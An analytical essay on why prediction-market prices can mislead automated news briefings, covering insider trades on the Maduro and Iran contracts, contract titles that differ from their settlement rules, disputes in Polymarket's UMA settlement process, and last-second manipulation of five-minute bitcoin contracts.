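A briefing on the evening of 2 January would have reported a roughly one-in-ten chance that Maduro would be removed. Four Pillars, a research firm, traced three purchases worth $20,000 by the suspected insider's account that evening and found that they barely moved the price. The price rose sharply later, as rumours of an invasion spread, but fell by about 30 points before the announcement. Someone who read it at 4:10 a.m. would have thought Maduro would probably stay in power through the month.

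Insiders have a reason to keep the price from reflecting what they know, because every cent it rises makes their next purchase more expensive. They do best by buying slowly and stopping before others notice. Their trades push the price in the right direction, but may not move it enough to be useful to a reader.

The charges, which the Justice Department announced on 23 April, are three counts of violating the Commodity Exchange Act, one of wire fraud and one of making an unlawful monetary transaction. The wire fraud count carries up to 20 years in prison and each of the others up to ten. Investment Executive's *CFTC alleges insider trading on prediction market* reports that the CFTC also brought a civil complaint, its first for insider trading in event contracts.

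Van Dyke pleaded not guilty and failed to get the case dismissed. His trial opened in New York on 8 December 2026. According to ABC News' *Lawyer denies US soldier used inside information to bet on Maduro’s capture* (2026), his lawyer told jurors that his client used no nonpublic information and that nobody had yet given the order to seize Maduro when Van Dyke placed the bets. Whatever the jury decides, the second point matters for reading prices. Even an informed purchase can be wrong, because someone who knows about a plan doesn't know that it will go ahead.

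### Search rankings and the strike on Iran

In May 2026, US authorities arrested Michele Spagnuolo, a Google security engineer. They accuse him of using internal search data to bet on Google's annual "Year in Search" rankings. Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* puts the alleged gains at over $1.2 million. His lawyers moved to dismiss the charges on 2 September, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). The search data already existed when he allegedly traded, so someone with this kind of information is closer to knowing the answer than someone who has seen a military plan.

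Suspicious trades also preceded the US strike on Iran on 28 February 2026. In the hours before it, six new Polymarket accounts bought "yes" shares for as little as 10 cents and made about $1.2 million in total, according to *ForesightFlow* (2026). Such a low price so close to the strike suggests that, here too, little of the information had reached the market when the accounts began buying.

Nobody knows how common trades on inside information are. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites a study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts that identified 1,950, about one in 900, as candidates for trading on nonpublic information. The study used a statistical test, which can't prove what the account holders knew. The same paper reports that 87.5% of documented insider cases involve contracts on whether something will happen by a given date, a type also common in news briefings.

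If insiders regularly moved prices before the news, prices should give early warning of surprises. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, tested this on 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that happened, dating each by the first report on the web. A day before that report, prices were on the correct side of 50 cents for only 56% of the events, compared with all 51 scheduled central bank decisions in the study. A reader waiting for the price to pass 50 cents would therefore have had no warning of nearly half these events the day before. This doesn't show that prices were badly calibrated, because the sample leaves out events that traders thought unlikely and that didn't happen.

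Fan and colleagues also found no group of accounts, including the most successful, whose trades helped predict an event within days once the current price was known. Following apparent insiders is therefore unlikely to help a briefing correct for a price that is too low.

### When news and prices repeat each other

Most price movements don't require manipulation or inside information, because traders react to the news. News outlets then report the new price. On 5 January 2026, Verma (2026), in *Trump’s Venezuela Strike Raises Odds Of A Broader War With Iran*, reported that Polymarket's price for an American strike on Iran by the end of the month had risen from 10% to 18% in a day, and linked the rise to the raid in Venezuela. A reader who already saw the raid as a sign of danger for Iran, and then took the higher price as confirmation, would have counted the raid twice.

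Counting the same evidence twice can change a forecast a lot. Suppose an event has a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and a newspaper publishes a report that is four times as likely to appear if the event is coming than if it isn't. The odds become 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. Traders read the report and move the price to 50 cents. If someone who has also read the report treats that price as separate evidence of the same strength, they multiply the odds by four again and arrive at 80%.

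The loop can also help a manipulator. If a briefing reports Dana's 45% and an editor or language model supplies a reason for the rise, traders may find the new price more believable, and some may buy. She could then sell at a higher price, perhaps for a profit. The usual argument that manipulation is expensive depends on the assumption that publicity doesn't bring in buyers.

Many publications now link news and prices. Fan and colleagues note that a US Army intelligence bulletin carried a proposal to use Polymarket odds as leading indicators of security threats. If an analyst bases a warning on those odds and traders then react to the warning, the new price partly reflects the old one, so it is not fully independent confirmation. Agreement between Polymarket and Kalshi adds little reassurance, because traders can watch both exchanges and profit from any difference.

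Briefing software can reduce double counting by storing the time of each price and looking for a report published before the price moved. An article that only quotes the odds doesn't count as a cause. If the software finds no earlier report, it can print "the price rose from 35 to 45 cents with no reported cause" and leave out any explanation from the language model.

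## How a contract's title can differ from what it pays on

Traders price the condition in a contract's rules, but a briefing prints the title, so even a current, well-calibrated price that is free of manipulation can mislead readers. Polymarket's documentation page *Resolution* says that the title describes the question but the rules "define how it resolves". Kalshi's help page *Market Rules* says that every market has its own rules and a named source for the outcome.

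A contract's title can change while its rules stay the same. Polymarket listed "Yoon in jail before September?", about South Korea's ousted president Yoon Suk Yeol, under rules that required only his arrest or detention. It later changed the title to "Yoon arrested before September?", according to Polymarket Guide's *Rule Pitfalls*, part of a handbook for the exchange's traders. A briefing that relied on the title would have reported a chance of jail before the edit and a chance of arrest after it, though traders were pricing the same condition both times.

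### Two conditions and one price

Suppose a contract titled "Will A invade B this year?" pays only if A tries to seize part of B. Traders think there is a 4% chance of that, and a separate 10% chance that A will only send in troops for a day, so the contract trades at 4 cents. A reader who would call either event an invasion should put the chance at 14%.

In general, if the price is a good estimate for the rules, then:

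chance of the title's event = price + chance that it happens but the contract doesn't pay − chance that the contract pays but it doesn't happen

The two corrections can cancel out, and for many contracts both are close to zero. Otherwise, the evidence on calibration doesn't help, because Le and the other researchers compared prices with settlements, which follow the contracts' rules. If contracts like the one above trade at 4 cents and pay out 4% of the time, they are perfectly calibrated, but every headline taken from their titles still gives a probability 10 points too low.

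### A raid that wasn't an invasion

The American raid on Caracas that captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026 killed 75 people, according to Quartz. Traders had bet more than $10.5 million on Polymarket contracts titled "Will the U.S. invade Venezuela by...?", most of it on the 31 January deadline. Under the rules, reproduced in Accrue's *Will the U.S. invade Venezuela by...?*, the contracts pay only for a US "military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela".

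After the raid, Polymarket added a note to the rules. Trump had said that the United States would "run" Venezuela, but Polymarket wrote that this statement alone did not turn a "snatch-and-extract mission" into an invasion. The price fell below 5%, and the January contract settled at zero.

A few days after the raid, a program that saw only the title would have written, "Markets see less than a 5% chance that the United States will invade Venezuela by the end of January." Some readers would find that absurd, and others might conclude that traders expected no more military action, which the price didn't measure either. An accurate sentence would be "Markets see less than a 5% chance of a US offensive to take control of Venezuelan territory by 31 January."

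One trader called Polymarket's decision "plainly absurd", but both readings have some support. The troops left with Maduro and held no ground, but a president's statement that he will run a country is some evidence of his intent. Rules about intent are harder to apply than rules about what soldiers do. Between the raid and the note, everyone knew what had happened in Caracas, so the price was mostly a forecast of how Polymarket would interpret one phrase, and readers could learn very little about Venezuela from it.

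Fortune (2026) reported that Polymarket's contract on Maduro leaving office by the end of January did pay out. A briefing could therefore have shown Maduro's removal as certain and an invasion as very unlikely, and both prices would have been correct under the contracts' rules.

The exchange's definition of a strike is narrow too. The rules for a group of contracts on another US strike on Venezuela, as reproduced by Struct, exclude artillery fire, ground incursions, naval shelling and cyberattacks. A second ground raid that took no territory might therefore count as neither an invasion nor a strike. A contract also settles as "No" if news reports can't confirm the time of a strike by the end of the second day after the deadline, even if confirmation comes later.

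### Out of office, but not by death

In mid-February 2026, Kalshi had an event group titled "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?". Solflare's *Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?*, a copy of the listing in a cryptocurrency wallet app, showed these prices:

| Deadline | Price of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Before 1 March | 6 cents |
| Before 1 April | 17 cents |
| Before 1 July | 32 cents |
| Before 1 September | 37 cents |

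An Israeli strike killed Khamenei on 28 February. Traders who held "yes" shares expected $1 for each, but the rules said that if he left office "solely because they have died", Kalshi would pay both sides according to the last price before his death. The Defiant's *Kalshi Faces Backlash Over Khamenei Market Resolution* gives that price as 39.5%, so 100 "yes" shares paid $39.50 instead of $100.

Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said the company doesn't list markets tied directly to death and writes its rules to stop people from profiting from a death. US commodity law prohibits trades based on death and war, according to WYSU's *Prediction market trader 'Magamyman' made $553,000 on death of Iran's supreme leader* (2026). Mansour also said the exception for deaths had been in the rules from the start, Breen reports in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market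 Backlash*. Kalshi refunded fees and reimbursed traders' net losses, though the rules did not require it to.

A briefing based on the contract's title would have read, "Markets give a 37% chance that Ali Khamenei will be out as supreme leader before September." Most readers would assume that the 37% included the chance of his death, but under the contract's rules it shouldn't have.

A little algebra shows what the price should have meant. Let *a* be the chance that the leader leaves office alive before the deadline, *d* the chance that he dies in office first, and *P* the price. A "yes" share is worth $1 in the first case, the last price before his death in the second, and nothing if he stays. If the price doesn't move much before his death, that last price is about *P*, so:

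*P* = *a* + *dP*, which gives *P* = *a* / (1 − *d*)

If a leader has a 20% chance of leaving office alive and a 15% chance of dying in office, the price should be 0.20 / 0.85, or 23.5 cents, because it is in effect the chance that he leaves given that he doesn't die in office. The chance that he will be out for any reason is 35%. The price excludes the risk of death, which may be most of what a reader wants to know about an old leader whose country is at risk of attack.

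Actual prices probably fell between those the two readings would imply. WYSU reports that people who had bet on Khamenei's departure expected a payout when he died, so many may not have accounted for the exception. Even a program that read the rules could not have worked out how many traders had read them too.

Other exchanges had contracts on the same leader, and Breen compared what happened to them.

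| Exchange | What the contract asked | What happened after his death |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Whether he would be out by a given date | Settled at the last price before his death |
| Polymarket | Whether he would be out by 28 February | Traders disputed whether news reports had confirmed the death in time |
| Gemini, a cryptocurrency exchange | Whether he would remain through 31 March or later dates | Settled as "No" |
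| PredictIt | Whether he would vacate the office by 1 May | Settled as "Yes" |

Polymarket's contract had no exception for death but was still unpaid on 3 March, after more than $115 million in trading, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026).

An earlier Polymarket contract, on whether Khamenei would be out in 2025, had the opposite problem. According to the copy of its rules on Struct, it covered removal from power "for any length of time", including detention or anything else that prevented him from doing his job. The contract would have paid "yes" if he had been under arrest for a few days, so a briefing based on its title could have overstated the chance of a lasting change.

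Kalshi amended its rulebook on 2 March to cover the death of anyone who is a contract's main subject. It now puts a warning about the rule at the top of its page on Iran's next supreme leader. The warning helps people who visit the page, but a program that copies only the title still won't capture it.

### Announcing a departure and leaving

"Leaves office" can refer to several different days. Under Kalshi's *LEAVEOFFICE*, terms the exchange reuses for many people and positions, a contract pays as soon as the person officially announces a departure no more than a year away. Death and medical leave don't count. Accrue's *Next leader out of power before 2027?* gives Polymarket's rules for the market of that name, under which an announced resignation "will not alone qualify" and a leader who stays on as caretaker has not left.

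If a prime minister announced on 1 December that she would step down in February, a Kalshi contract on her leaving before January would pay at once under the *LEAVEOFFICE* terms. Under Polymarket's wording, she would still count as in power at the end of the year. If traders had expected the announcement and priced the Kalshi contract at 90 cents in November, a briefing based on its title would have reported a 90% chance that she would be gone by January, even if nearly everyone expected her to be in office at New Year.

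Kalshi's contracts don't all use the same date. Another set of terms from Kalshi distinguishes the day a departure is announced, the day the person submits a resignation, the day it takes effect and the day they leave. If the contract doesn't name one of these, the effective date counts, and a reader couldn't tell this from the title.

### Two thermometers in New York

Kalshi and Polymarket both list contracts on the highest temperature in New York City on a given day. Kalshi's *NHIGH* uses the National Weather Service's daily report for Central Park. According to the rules in Accrue's *Highest temperature in NYC on May 27?*, Polymarket uses the LaGuardia Airport reading published by the website Weather Underground. The airport is several miles from Central Park.

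A program that matches contracts by title might write, "Kalshi traders expect a high of 84–85°F in New York tomorrow, but Polymarket traders expect 86–87°F." Both groups could be right, because their contracts pay on thermometers in different places, but the sentence makes them appear to disagree. Averaging the two prices would be worse, since the result would not describe either place.

The measurements differ in smaller ways too. During daylight saving time, Kalshi counts the day from 1:00 a.m. to 12:59 a.m. the next morning. Under its terms, a contract on a temperature "greater than" 85 doesn't pay if the high is exactly 85. Weather Underground displays a daily high in two places on the same page, and the newer Polymarket rules in Orrery's *Highest temperature in NYC on August 6?* specify which one counts if they differ.

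A one-degree difference between weather stations, though too small to matter for everyday decisions, matters for the probabilities. Many of the contracts cover a range of only two degrees, so that difference can change which contract pays.

Third-party catalogues can also give contracts misleading titles. One example is ClearMarket's *Will the highest temperature in New York City on June 2, 2026* (2026), an entry in a catalogue that offers its records to AI programs. The catalogue's heading for that day's Kalshi contracts is about whether the temperature would exceed 90°F. The contracts ranged from below 73°F to above 80°F, and the one priced at 99% was for the mid-70s. A program that combined the heading with the highest price would wrongly report a 99% chance of a high above 90°F.

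### Contracts on words

Polymarket listed a group of "mentions" contracts on words that Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, might say at a July press conference. The group was titled "What will Powell say during July Press Conference?", and one option was labeled "Step/Stepping Down". According to Polymarket Guide's *Bad Market Descriptions*, some traders were unsure whether the word "step" alone would be enough, as in "the next step". Polymarket clarified that only "step down" or "stepping down" would count.

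That confusion affected traders, but a briefing could make a much worse mistake. Polymarket's data feed puts the option's label and the group's title in different places. A language model that received only the label and a price of 20 cents might well write, "Markets give Powell a 20% chance of stepping down in July." But the contract depended on what Powell said, not on whether he resigned. It would presumably have paid "yes" even if he had told reporters "I am not stepping down".

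The title "Will Trump jail Elon Musk?" is similarly misleading. According to Polymarket Guide, the contract required Musk to serve time in jail, whoever sent him there. It could have paid out after a conviction in a case unrelated to Trump, and a headline about Trump jailing a rival would then have been false.

### When the meaning changes after listing

Polymarket can add clarifications while people are trading, so reading the rules once isn't always enough. One of its contracts was titled "Elon Musk out as Head of DOGE in 2025?", after the government-efficiency department that Musk was widely thought to run. In February 2025, the White House stated that he was neither the department's administrator nor one of its employees. Polymarket Guide's *Market Clarifications* quotes the exchange's conclusion that the contract should therefore settle as "Yes". A briefing that reported this as "Musk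 is out at DOGE" would have implied that he had left, but the White House had only described his formal position.

The same guide warns that a clarification to one contract can affect others with similar wording, such as those on Musk leaving the Trump administration. A program that stored the rules of those other contracts a week earlier may detect no change in them.

Another contract was on whether Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, would testify before Congress in 2025. When a House committee summoned her to an interview in prison, the price moved to about 50 cents. Traders were largely split on whether a prison interview counted as testimony, so the natural sentence for a briefing, "Markets are split on whether Maxwell will testify", would have been misleading. According to the guide, Polymarket then worded its clarification to leave that question open.

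### Look-alike contracts on different exchanges

The cases so far are memorable ones, and they don't show how common the problem is. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, provide the broadest evidence. They collected 102,275 events from ten real-money exchanges up to August 2025, leaving out sport, and looked for contracts on different exchanges that pay on the same thing. Comparing every event with every other would have meant about 10 billion pairs, so they narrowed the search in steps:

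1. They kept only pairs on different exchanges, in the same subject category, that were open at the same time.
2. They turned the text of each listing into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and kept the 20 closest matches for each.
3. A language model compared the titles, rules, deadlines and sources. It decided whether two contracts were the same claim, whether one was a stricter version of the other, or whether they were unrelated.

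A contract on Trump winning at least 300 electoral votes, for example, is a stricter version of one on Trump winning the election. A person independently labelled 1,000 pairs to check the last step. These labels agreed closely with the model's (kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

About 6% of the events had a match or a stricter version on another exchange. These were often the kind of event the news covers, and they usually stayed open for several weeks, compared with just over a day for the median event in the whole collection.

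Among the 1,000 most traded matches, prices typically remained inconsistent by 2–4% even after Gebele and Matthes allowed for trading costs. In the simplest case, a trader could pay about 97 cents in total for "yes" on one exchange and "no" on the other, and collect $1 whatever happened. They conclude that such gaps persist mainly because the trader has to keep money on both exchanges until settlement and can't cancel one position against the other. They don't think traders on the two exchanges simply disagree about the event.

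The researchers compared the settlement criteria and known outcomes of the pairs marked as identical and found only one mismatch, the New York temperature contract. This suggests that look-alike contracts usually settle the same way, but it is weaker evidence that their prices mean the same thing.

The first is the language model's instructions, which were to ignore "alternate but standard data sources" and minor differences in definition. If only one contract covered an unusual case, the model was to treat the pair as identical unless the difference was realistic and important. These instructions are sensible for a study of price gaps, but they make it easier for the model to overlook a different weather station or an exception for death.

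Comparing how two contracts settled reveals a difference in their terms only if the unusual case occurs. Suppose two exchanges list contracts on a leader's departure, and only one makes an exception for death. If the leader stays in office, both contracts settle as "No". The comparison would find no mismatch, although the prices should have differed for as long as traders thought the leader might die.

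The 2024 presidential election gives some idea of how much wording contributes to a price gap between platforms. Polymarket's contract on Trump paid when the major networks called the race for him, while Kalshi's paid on his inauguration in January. Trump could have won and then died or otherwise failed to take office, so Polymarket's price should have been slightly higher. Gebele and Matthes found that the gap averaged about 3 cents before election night and reached a maximum of 7. They name the different rules as a primary source of the gap.

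The rules probably explain only part of that gap. In Crane and Strumpf's figures, Trump's price over the last month averaged 59.5% on Polymarket and 57.1% on Kalshi. Since 57.1 is 96% of 59.5, if wording were the only cause, traders must have thought that Trump had a 4% chance of not being inaugurated if he won. That seems high for a period of less than three months. A briefing could have used either price to say who was likely to win.

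A gap of two or three points between exchanges is normal, but a gap of 20 points is a reason to suspect that the contracts are worded differently. On 7 January 2026, Polymarket's contract on the United States acquiring sovereignty over Greenland by the end of the year stood at 16%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uncertain Bets on Greenland, Venezuela Test Prediction Markets* (2026). The Kalshi contract that Harry Enten showed on CNN that month had reached 36%, but it was about buying the island and ran until the end of Trump's term. Reporting that "markets disagree over Greenland" would therefore have been wrong, or at least unproven.

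### The case for trusting titles

Most titles are a good enough guide to what the contract pays on. A contract on who wins a match, whether the Fed cuts rates in March or which party takes the Senate pays on what almost any reader would expect. Sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections account for most of Polymarket's trading, and many of those contracts have simple conditions. Traders challenge very few settlements, and Polymarket says it issues clarifications "in rare cases".

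Narrow rules are also a strength. Nobody can settle a contract on an "invasion" without deciding what the word covers, and it is better to decide beforehand. Polymarket once listed a contract on whether Joe Biden was "senile" during a debate without defining the term, and the contract ended in a 50/50 split. The definition in the Venezuela contract annoyed traders, but it gave the price a clearer meaning than the title alone would have. A briefing is at fault if it reports the price without the definition.

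However, the dispute rate is a poor measure of how often titles mislead readers. Nobody needs to dispute a temperature contract that settles on the LaGuardia reading, because every trader can see that rule, but the reader of a briefing can't. Disputed contracts also attract far more trading than most, so a briefing that ranks contracts by volume is more likely to include them. A news briefing would also leave out most of the simplest contracts. Once a program has removed sport and cryptocurrency, a larger share of the remaining contracts depends on the meaning of words such as "strike" and "deal".

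### Which news questions to check first

The risk is highest when an event happens in stages, when one word covers acts of very different size, or when governments have reasons to describe the same act differently. Wars, resignations, ceasefires and deals often meet all three conditions. The last column of the table gives wording a briefing could use if the contract's rules matched it.

| Subject | What the rules may turn on | Wording that avoids the problem |
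|---|---|---|
| War | Whether troops mean to hold territory, and which weapons count | "a US air or missile strike on Venezuelan soil by 31 March" |
| Resignation | Announcement or actual departure, caretakers, death | "will announce her resignation by 31 December" |
| Ceasefire | Whether one side's declaration is enough, and whether the fighting has to stop | "both governments will announce a ceasefire by 30 June" |
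| Deal | Agreement in principle or signature, and who has to confirm it | "will sign a minerals agreement by 31 May" |

Small differences in contract wording can cause errors in a briefing's calculations as well as its text. In 2025, Polymarket had two contracts on a minerals deal between the United States and Ukraine. "Ukraine agrees to Trump mineral deal before April?" required only an agreement, while "Trump x Ukraine mineral deal signed before June?" required a signature. A program might treat them as one event with two deadlines and subtract the first price from the second to get the chance of a deal in April or May. If traders expected a quick agreement and a slow signing, the later contract could cost less than the earlier one, and the program would report a negative probability.

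The deadline shown for a group of contracts can also be wrong for some of them. Accrue's copy of the Venezuela listing shows one set of rules for the whole group, with a deadline of 31 December 2025, above contracts that ran until the end of January and the end of March 2026. Solflare's copy of the Khamenei listing gives only the September rule for contracts with four different deadlines. Briefing software should therefore take the rules from the record of the contract it is quoting, not from the group's page. A contract whose condition doesn't fit in one sentence is a poor choice for a short briefing, even if it is heavily traded.

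## How contracts are settled and when settlement departs from the event

Someone has to decide whether an event met a contract's rules, and the contract pays on that decision even if it is wrong. Traders are therefore forecasting the decision. This is usually the same as forecasting the event, because outcomes such as who won a football match are easy to check. The two can differ when the rules are vague or when the people applying them interpret them unexpectedly.

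### How Polymarket reaches an answer

Polymarket's global platform uses a procedure from UMA, a cryptocurrency project that supplies blockchains with facts about the outside world. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, traced it through 185,550 contracts up to the end of November 2025. It works like this:

1. Someone proposes an answer, which can be "yes", "no" or a 50/50 split, and puts up a bond, a sum they lose if the answer turns out to be wrong.
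2. A challenge period begins. If nobody objects before it ends, the answer stands and the contract settles, usually within minutes.
3. Anyone who disagrees can dispute the answer. The first dispute usually cancels the proposal and sends the contract back to step 1.
4. If someone disputes the replacement answer too, the question can go to a vote of people who hold UMA's token.

Most contracts never get past step 2. Traders disputed 1,604 of 159,447 proposed answers, about 1 in 100. Of the 1,477 restarts, 253 drew another dispute, or about 17 in 100. The median wait from that dispute to settlement was between 2.8 and 3.7 days, depending on the software version.

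People with more tokens have more votes, and UMA rewards those who vote with the winning side and penalizes the others. A voter who believes the answer is "yes" but expects 70% of the tokens to go to "no" therefore does better by voting "no". Cross's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* cites a Bloomberg analysis in which nine accounts cast about half of all the tokens voted on Polymarket questions over three years. The nine almost always voted together and won. They may decide the outcomes, or most questions may just have an obvious answer. Some voters also have money on the contracts they are judging, which is a clearer problem. The professional trader known as Domer accuses UMA.rocks, a group that pools its members' votes, of this.

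*Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that the settlement procedure is open to manipulation. The procedure may also change, because Polymarket is testing a new system with "modular" settlement methods, according to *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026).

### How Kalshi reaches an answer

Kalshi settles its own contracts. It files each contract's terms with the CFTC and compares the named source with those terms, without a bond or a vote by token holders. This makes it clear who is responsible, but the company that wrote the rules also interprets them, as it did in the Khamenei case. Cross notes that Kalshi's settlements have caused controversy too.

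### Why 99 cents does not mean settled

Suppose an election result is announced in the morning and the winner's $1 contract costs 99 cents at noon. A buyer gains 1 cent if the settlement matches the announced result and loses 99 cents if it doesn't, so before fees they break even when the chance of a contrary settlement is 1%. The interest lost by waiting a day or two for payment explains almost none of the 1-cent gap between the price and the payout.

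A reader therefore can't tell from a 99-cent price whether the event is certain and the settlement procedure carries a small risk, or whether a little doubt remains about the event itself. Even after an answer is proposed, a dispute can still reverse it.

Briefing software should call a contract settled only when the status field in the exchange's record shows that it is. It should rely on news reports to establish that the event itself happened, and these will often appear days before the settlement.

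### Strategy's 32 bitcoin

Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is a software company that holds a large amount of bitcoin. Polymarket listed contracts on whether it would sell any by various dates. The rules for the 31 May 2026 contract required only that the company "sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET" that day. The main sources for settlement were information from the company and blockchain data, and the secondary source was a consensus of credible reporting.

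On 1 June, Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin for $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May. Within hours the price of "Yes" rose to 81 cents. Polymarket then added a note to the rules: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The price fell to almost nothing. Traders twice disputed the proposed answer of "No", but the contract settled as "No". The contracts for 30 June and 31 December settled as "Yes".

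| Time | Price of "yes" | What the price measured |
|---|---|---|
| Before the filing | Not reported | The chance of a sale by 31 May that would count |
| After the filing, before the note | Up to 81 cents | The chance that a sale disclosed a day late would count |
| After the note | Below 1 cent | The chance that UMA's voters would overrule the note |

Strategy's filing disclosed that the company had sold bitcoin in May. A briefing that afternoon could still have printed "Markets give an 81% chance that Strategy sold bitcoin by 31 May", and one the next morning could have put the chance at under 1%. Both would have been absurd, because the company had already confirmed the sale.

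The error gets worse if a program compares deadlines. With the May contract at zero and the June contract at 100, subtracting the May price from the June price gives a 100% chance that the first sale came in June, although it came in May.

The traders who objected seem to have the better case on the text. The practical argument for Polymarket's reading is that without a deadline for confirmation, nobody could safely settle such a contract as "No", because a company might disclose a May sale in August. But Polymarket wrote such a deadline into its rules for the Venezuela strike contracts and not for this one, and under its own documentation, clarifications can't change a question's fundamental intent. One of the traders, who says he lost $500,000, also argued that Polymarket would have closed the contract on 31 May if disclosure had been part of the test, but this is weaker evidence because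 contracts on Polymarket normally trade until they settle.

### Zelensky's suit

Settling the contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025 depended on whether the outfit he wore counted as a suit. Anyone could see the outfit in photographs, and there was no late filing or hidden fact to complicate the decision.

The first proposed answer, on 1 July, was "Yes". The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the contract settled as "No" after nine days and several disputes. A menswear expert had told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people wouldn't think of it as one.

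By July, the period in which Zelensky had to wear a suit was over, so the price was a forecast of how UMA's voters would settle the contract. A sensible trader would have studied the voters as well as the jacket. In May, UMA had settled an earlier contract by treating a similar outfit as not a suit, and that precedent made "No" more likely regardless of how people judged the clothes.

More than 57% of the contract's $242 million in volume, or about $138 million, came in the last six days, after the contract should have settled. A briefing that ranked contracts by 24-hour volume would probably have put it near the top just when its price no longer contained any news.

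Critics pointed out that all of UMA's tokens were worth only $95 million, much less than the trading volume. Comparing the tokens' value with volume exaggerates the incentive to buy votes, because a dishonest voter's potential winnings depend on open positions. The Defiant reported that there was no proof of manipulation, and UMA's co-founder denied that any had occurred.

A similar argument arose a year later over Polymarket's contract on a peace deal with Iran, with $345 million at issue. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported that the contract went into dispute because an interim agreement might not count as "permanent". A reader would learn more from one sentence on what the two governments had signed than from any price during that dispute.

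### Notes added after listing

Late notes like the one in the Strategy case are uncommon. Nechepurenko found that contracts' creators issued 1,549 clarifications, affecting 1,350 contracts, or about 1 in 137.

Most clarifications arrived before anyone had proposed an answer. Nechepurenko matched each clarification to every settlement request it could affect, since a contract that restarts has more than one, and this gave 1,711 pairs. In 83% of them, the clarification came after the request and before the first proposed answer. Polymarket's newer software creates the request when it lists the contract, so these clarifications mostly appeared while people were trading. In another 9% of pairs, the clarification came after a restart, when the contract was usually already in dispute.

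A note that comes before the first proposed answer can still come after the event. The Strategy note followed the company's disclosure, and on Cross's account it seems to have come before the first proposal. Nechepurenko's data can't show how many of the 83% came after the event, because the blockchain doesn't record when the deciding event happened.

Briefing software should therefore download a contract's rules each time it quotes the price and compare them with the previous copy. A change in the rules may explain a price movement better than anything in the news. A program that reads updates to the rules directly from the blockchain also has to check who posted them, because Polymarket's software lets any account post one. At least 12 of the 1,570 updates did not come from the contract's creator.

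### Which contracts end in dispute

The type of source makes a large difference. Mahrous and Di Pietro calculated how often traders disputed Polymarket contracts that relied on different ones.

| What decides the outcome | Share of contracts disputed |
|---|---|
| A price feed on a blockchain | 0.08% |
| A sports official | 0.15% |
| A financial data feed | 0.26% |
| The contract's description alone | 0.66% |
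| No identifiable source | 1.01% |
| Whether a person or news outlet mentions a word | 1.64% |
| Entertainment references, such as box-office trackers | 3.79% |

The last figure is based on only 18 disputes in 475 contracts. Disputes are generally rare when the source reports a number and common when someone has to interpret media coverage. Most contracts in a news briefing will require that kind of interpretation.

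Some subjects attract more disputes than others, so the researchers also matched each disputed contract with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. In this comparison, each extra school grade of reading difficulty in a contract's rules went with 23% higher odds of dispute, so rules four grades harder had about 2.3 times the odds. In a separate comparison, contracts with no identifiable source had about five times the odds of dispute of those that used a mechanical feed.

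Contracts with at least one clause about an unusual case, such as a postponement, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute, but among those contracts, fuller coverage of unusual cases went with lower odds. Mahrous and Di Pietro think creators add such clauses when they foresee trouble. If so, a single exception may be a warning sign, even though adding more might help. These are associations, and nobody has tested whether rewriting a contract's rules prevents disputes.

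None of this is a good guide to which contracts will be disputed. Among the 5% of contracts that the researchers' model rated riskiest, only about 1.7% ended in dispute. A program that excluded all of them would drop about 58 undisputed contracts for every disputed one and still miss almost three quarters of the disputes.

Cases like these seem to be rare. Traders disputed about 1 in 320 of the contracts that Mahrous and Di Pietro could check. Nechepurenko's figure of 1 in 100 is higher, but it counts proposed answers instead of contracts and covers a different period. First answers matched the final settlement more than 99.7% of the time on Polymarket's newest version of the software between September and November 2025.

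The reply is right about contracts in general. At a rate of 1 in 320, a briefing that covers ten new contracts a week will include one or two disputed ones a year. If all its contracts settle from their descriptions alone, the rate is 0.66%, or three or four a year. It will include more if the software ranks contracts by volume, because disputed contracts attract far more than their share of trading. A few cases a year are manageable if the software can recognize them, but they are likely to be among the biggest stories the briefing covers.

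The dispute rate also isn't an error rate, because a dispute can correct a bad answer.

### Moving the source

A precise source prevents disputes, but it also lets a dishonest trader know what to manipulate. Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contract, launched on 12 February 2026, pays if bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Until August, it settled on a single reading of a price feed. Someone holding "yes" could buy bitcoin itself in the last few seconds, push up the reading and collect on the contract.

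*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* presents strong evidence that people manipulated settlement. After the contracts launched, net buying or selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the final ten seconds of each window. The increase was nearly four times as large when the contract was close to even, which is when a small price change is most likely to alter the outcome. In those close cases, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by real news would have lasted.

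The researchers classified the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. A side priced at 90 to 100 cents just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when a late push went against it.

That 34% doesn't prove manipulation by itself, since any large late order, honest or not, would cause more upsets. The effect of a change in the settlement rule is more convincing. In August, Polymarket began settling on an average price, which from 14 August covered the final 60 seconds. A ten-second push could then move the result by only a sixth as much, and the burst of late trading largely disappeared. The 921 accounts that the researchers had identified as manipulators made $7.4 million from manipulated windows in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in an equal period after it.

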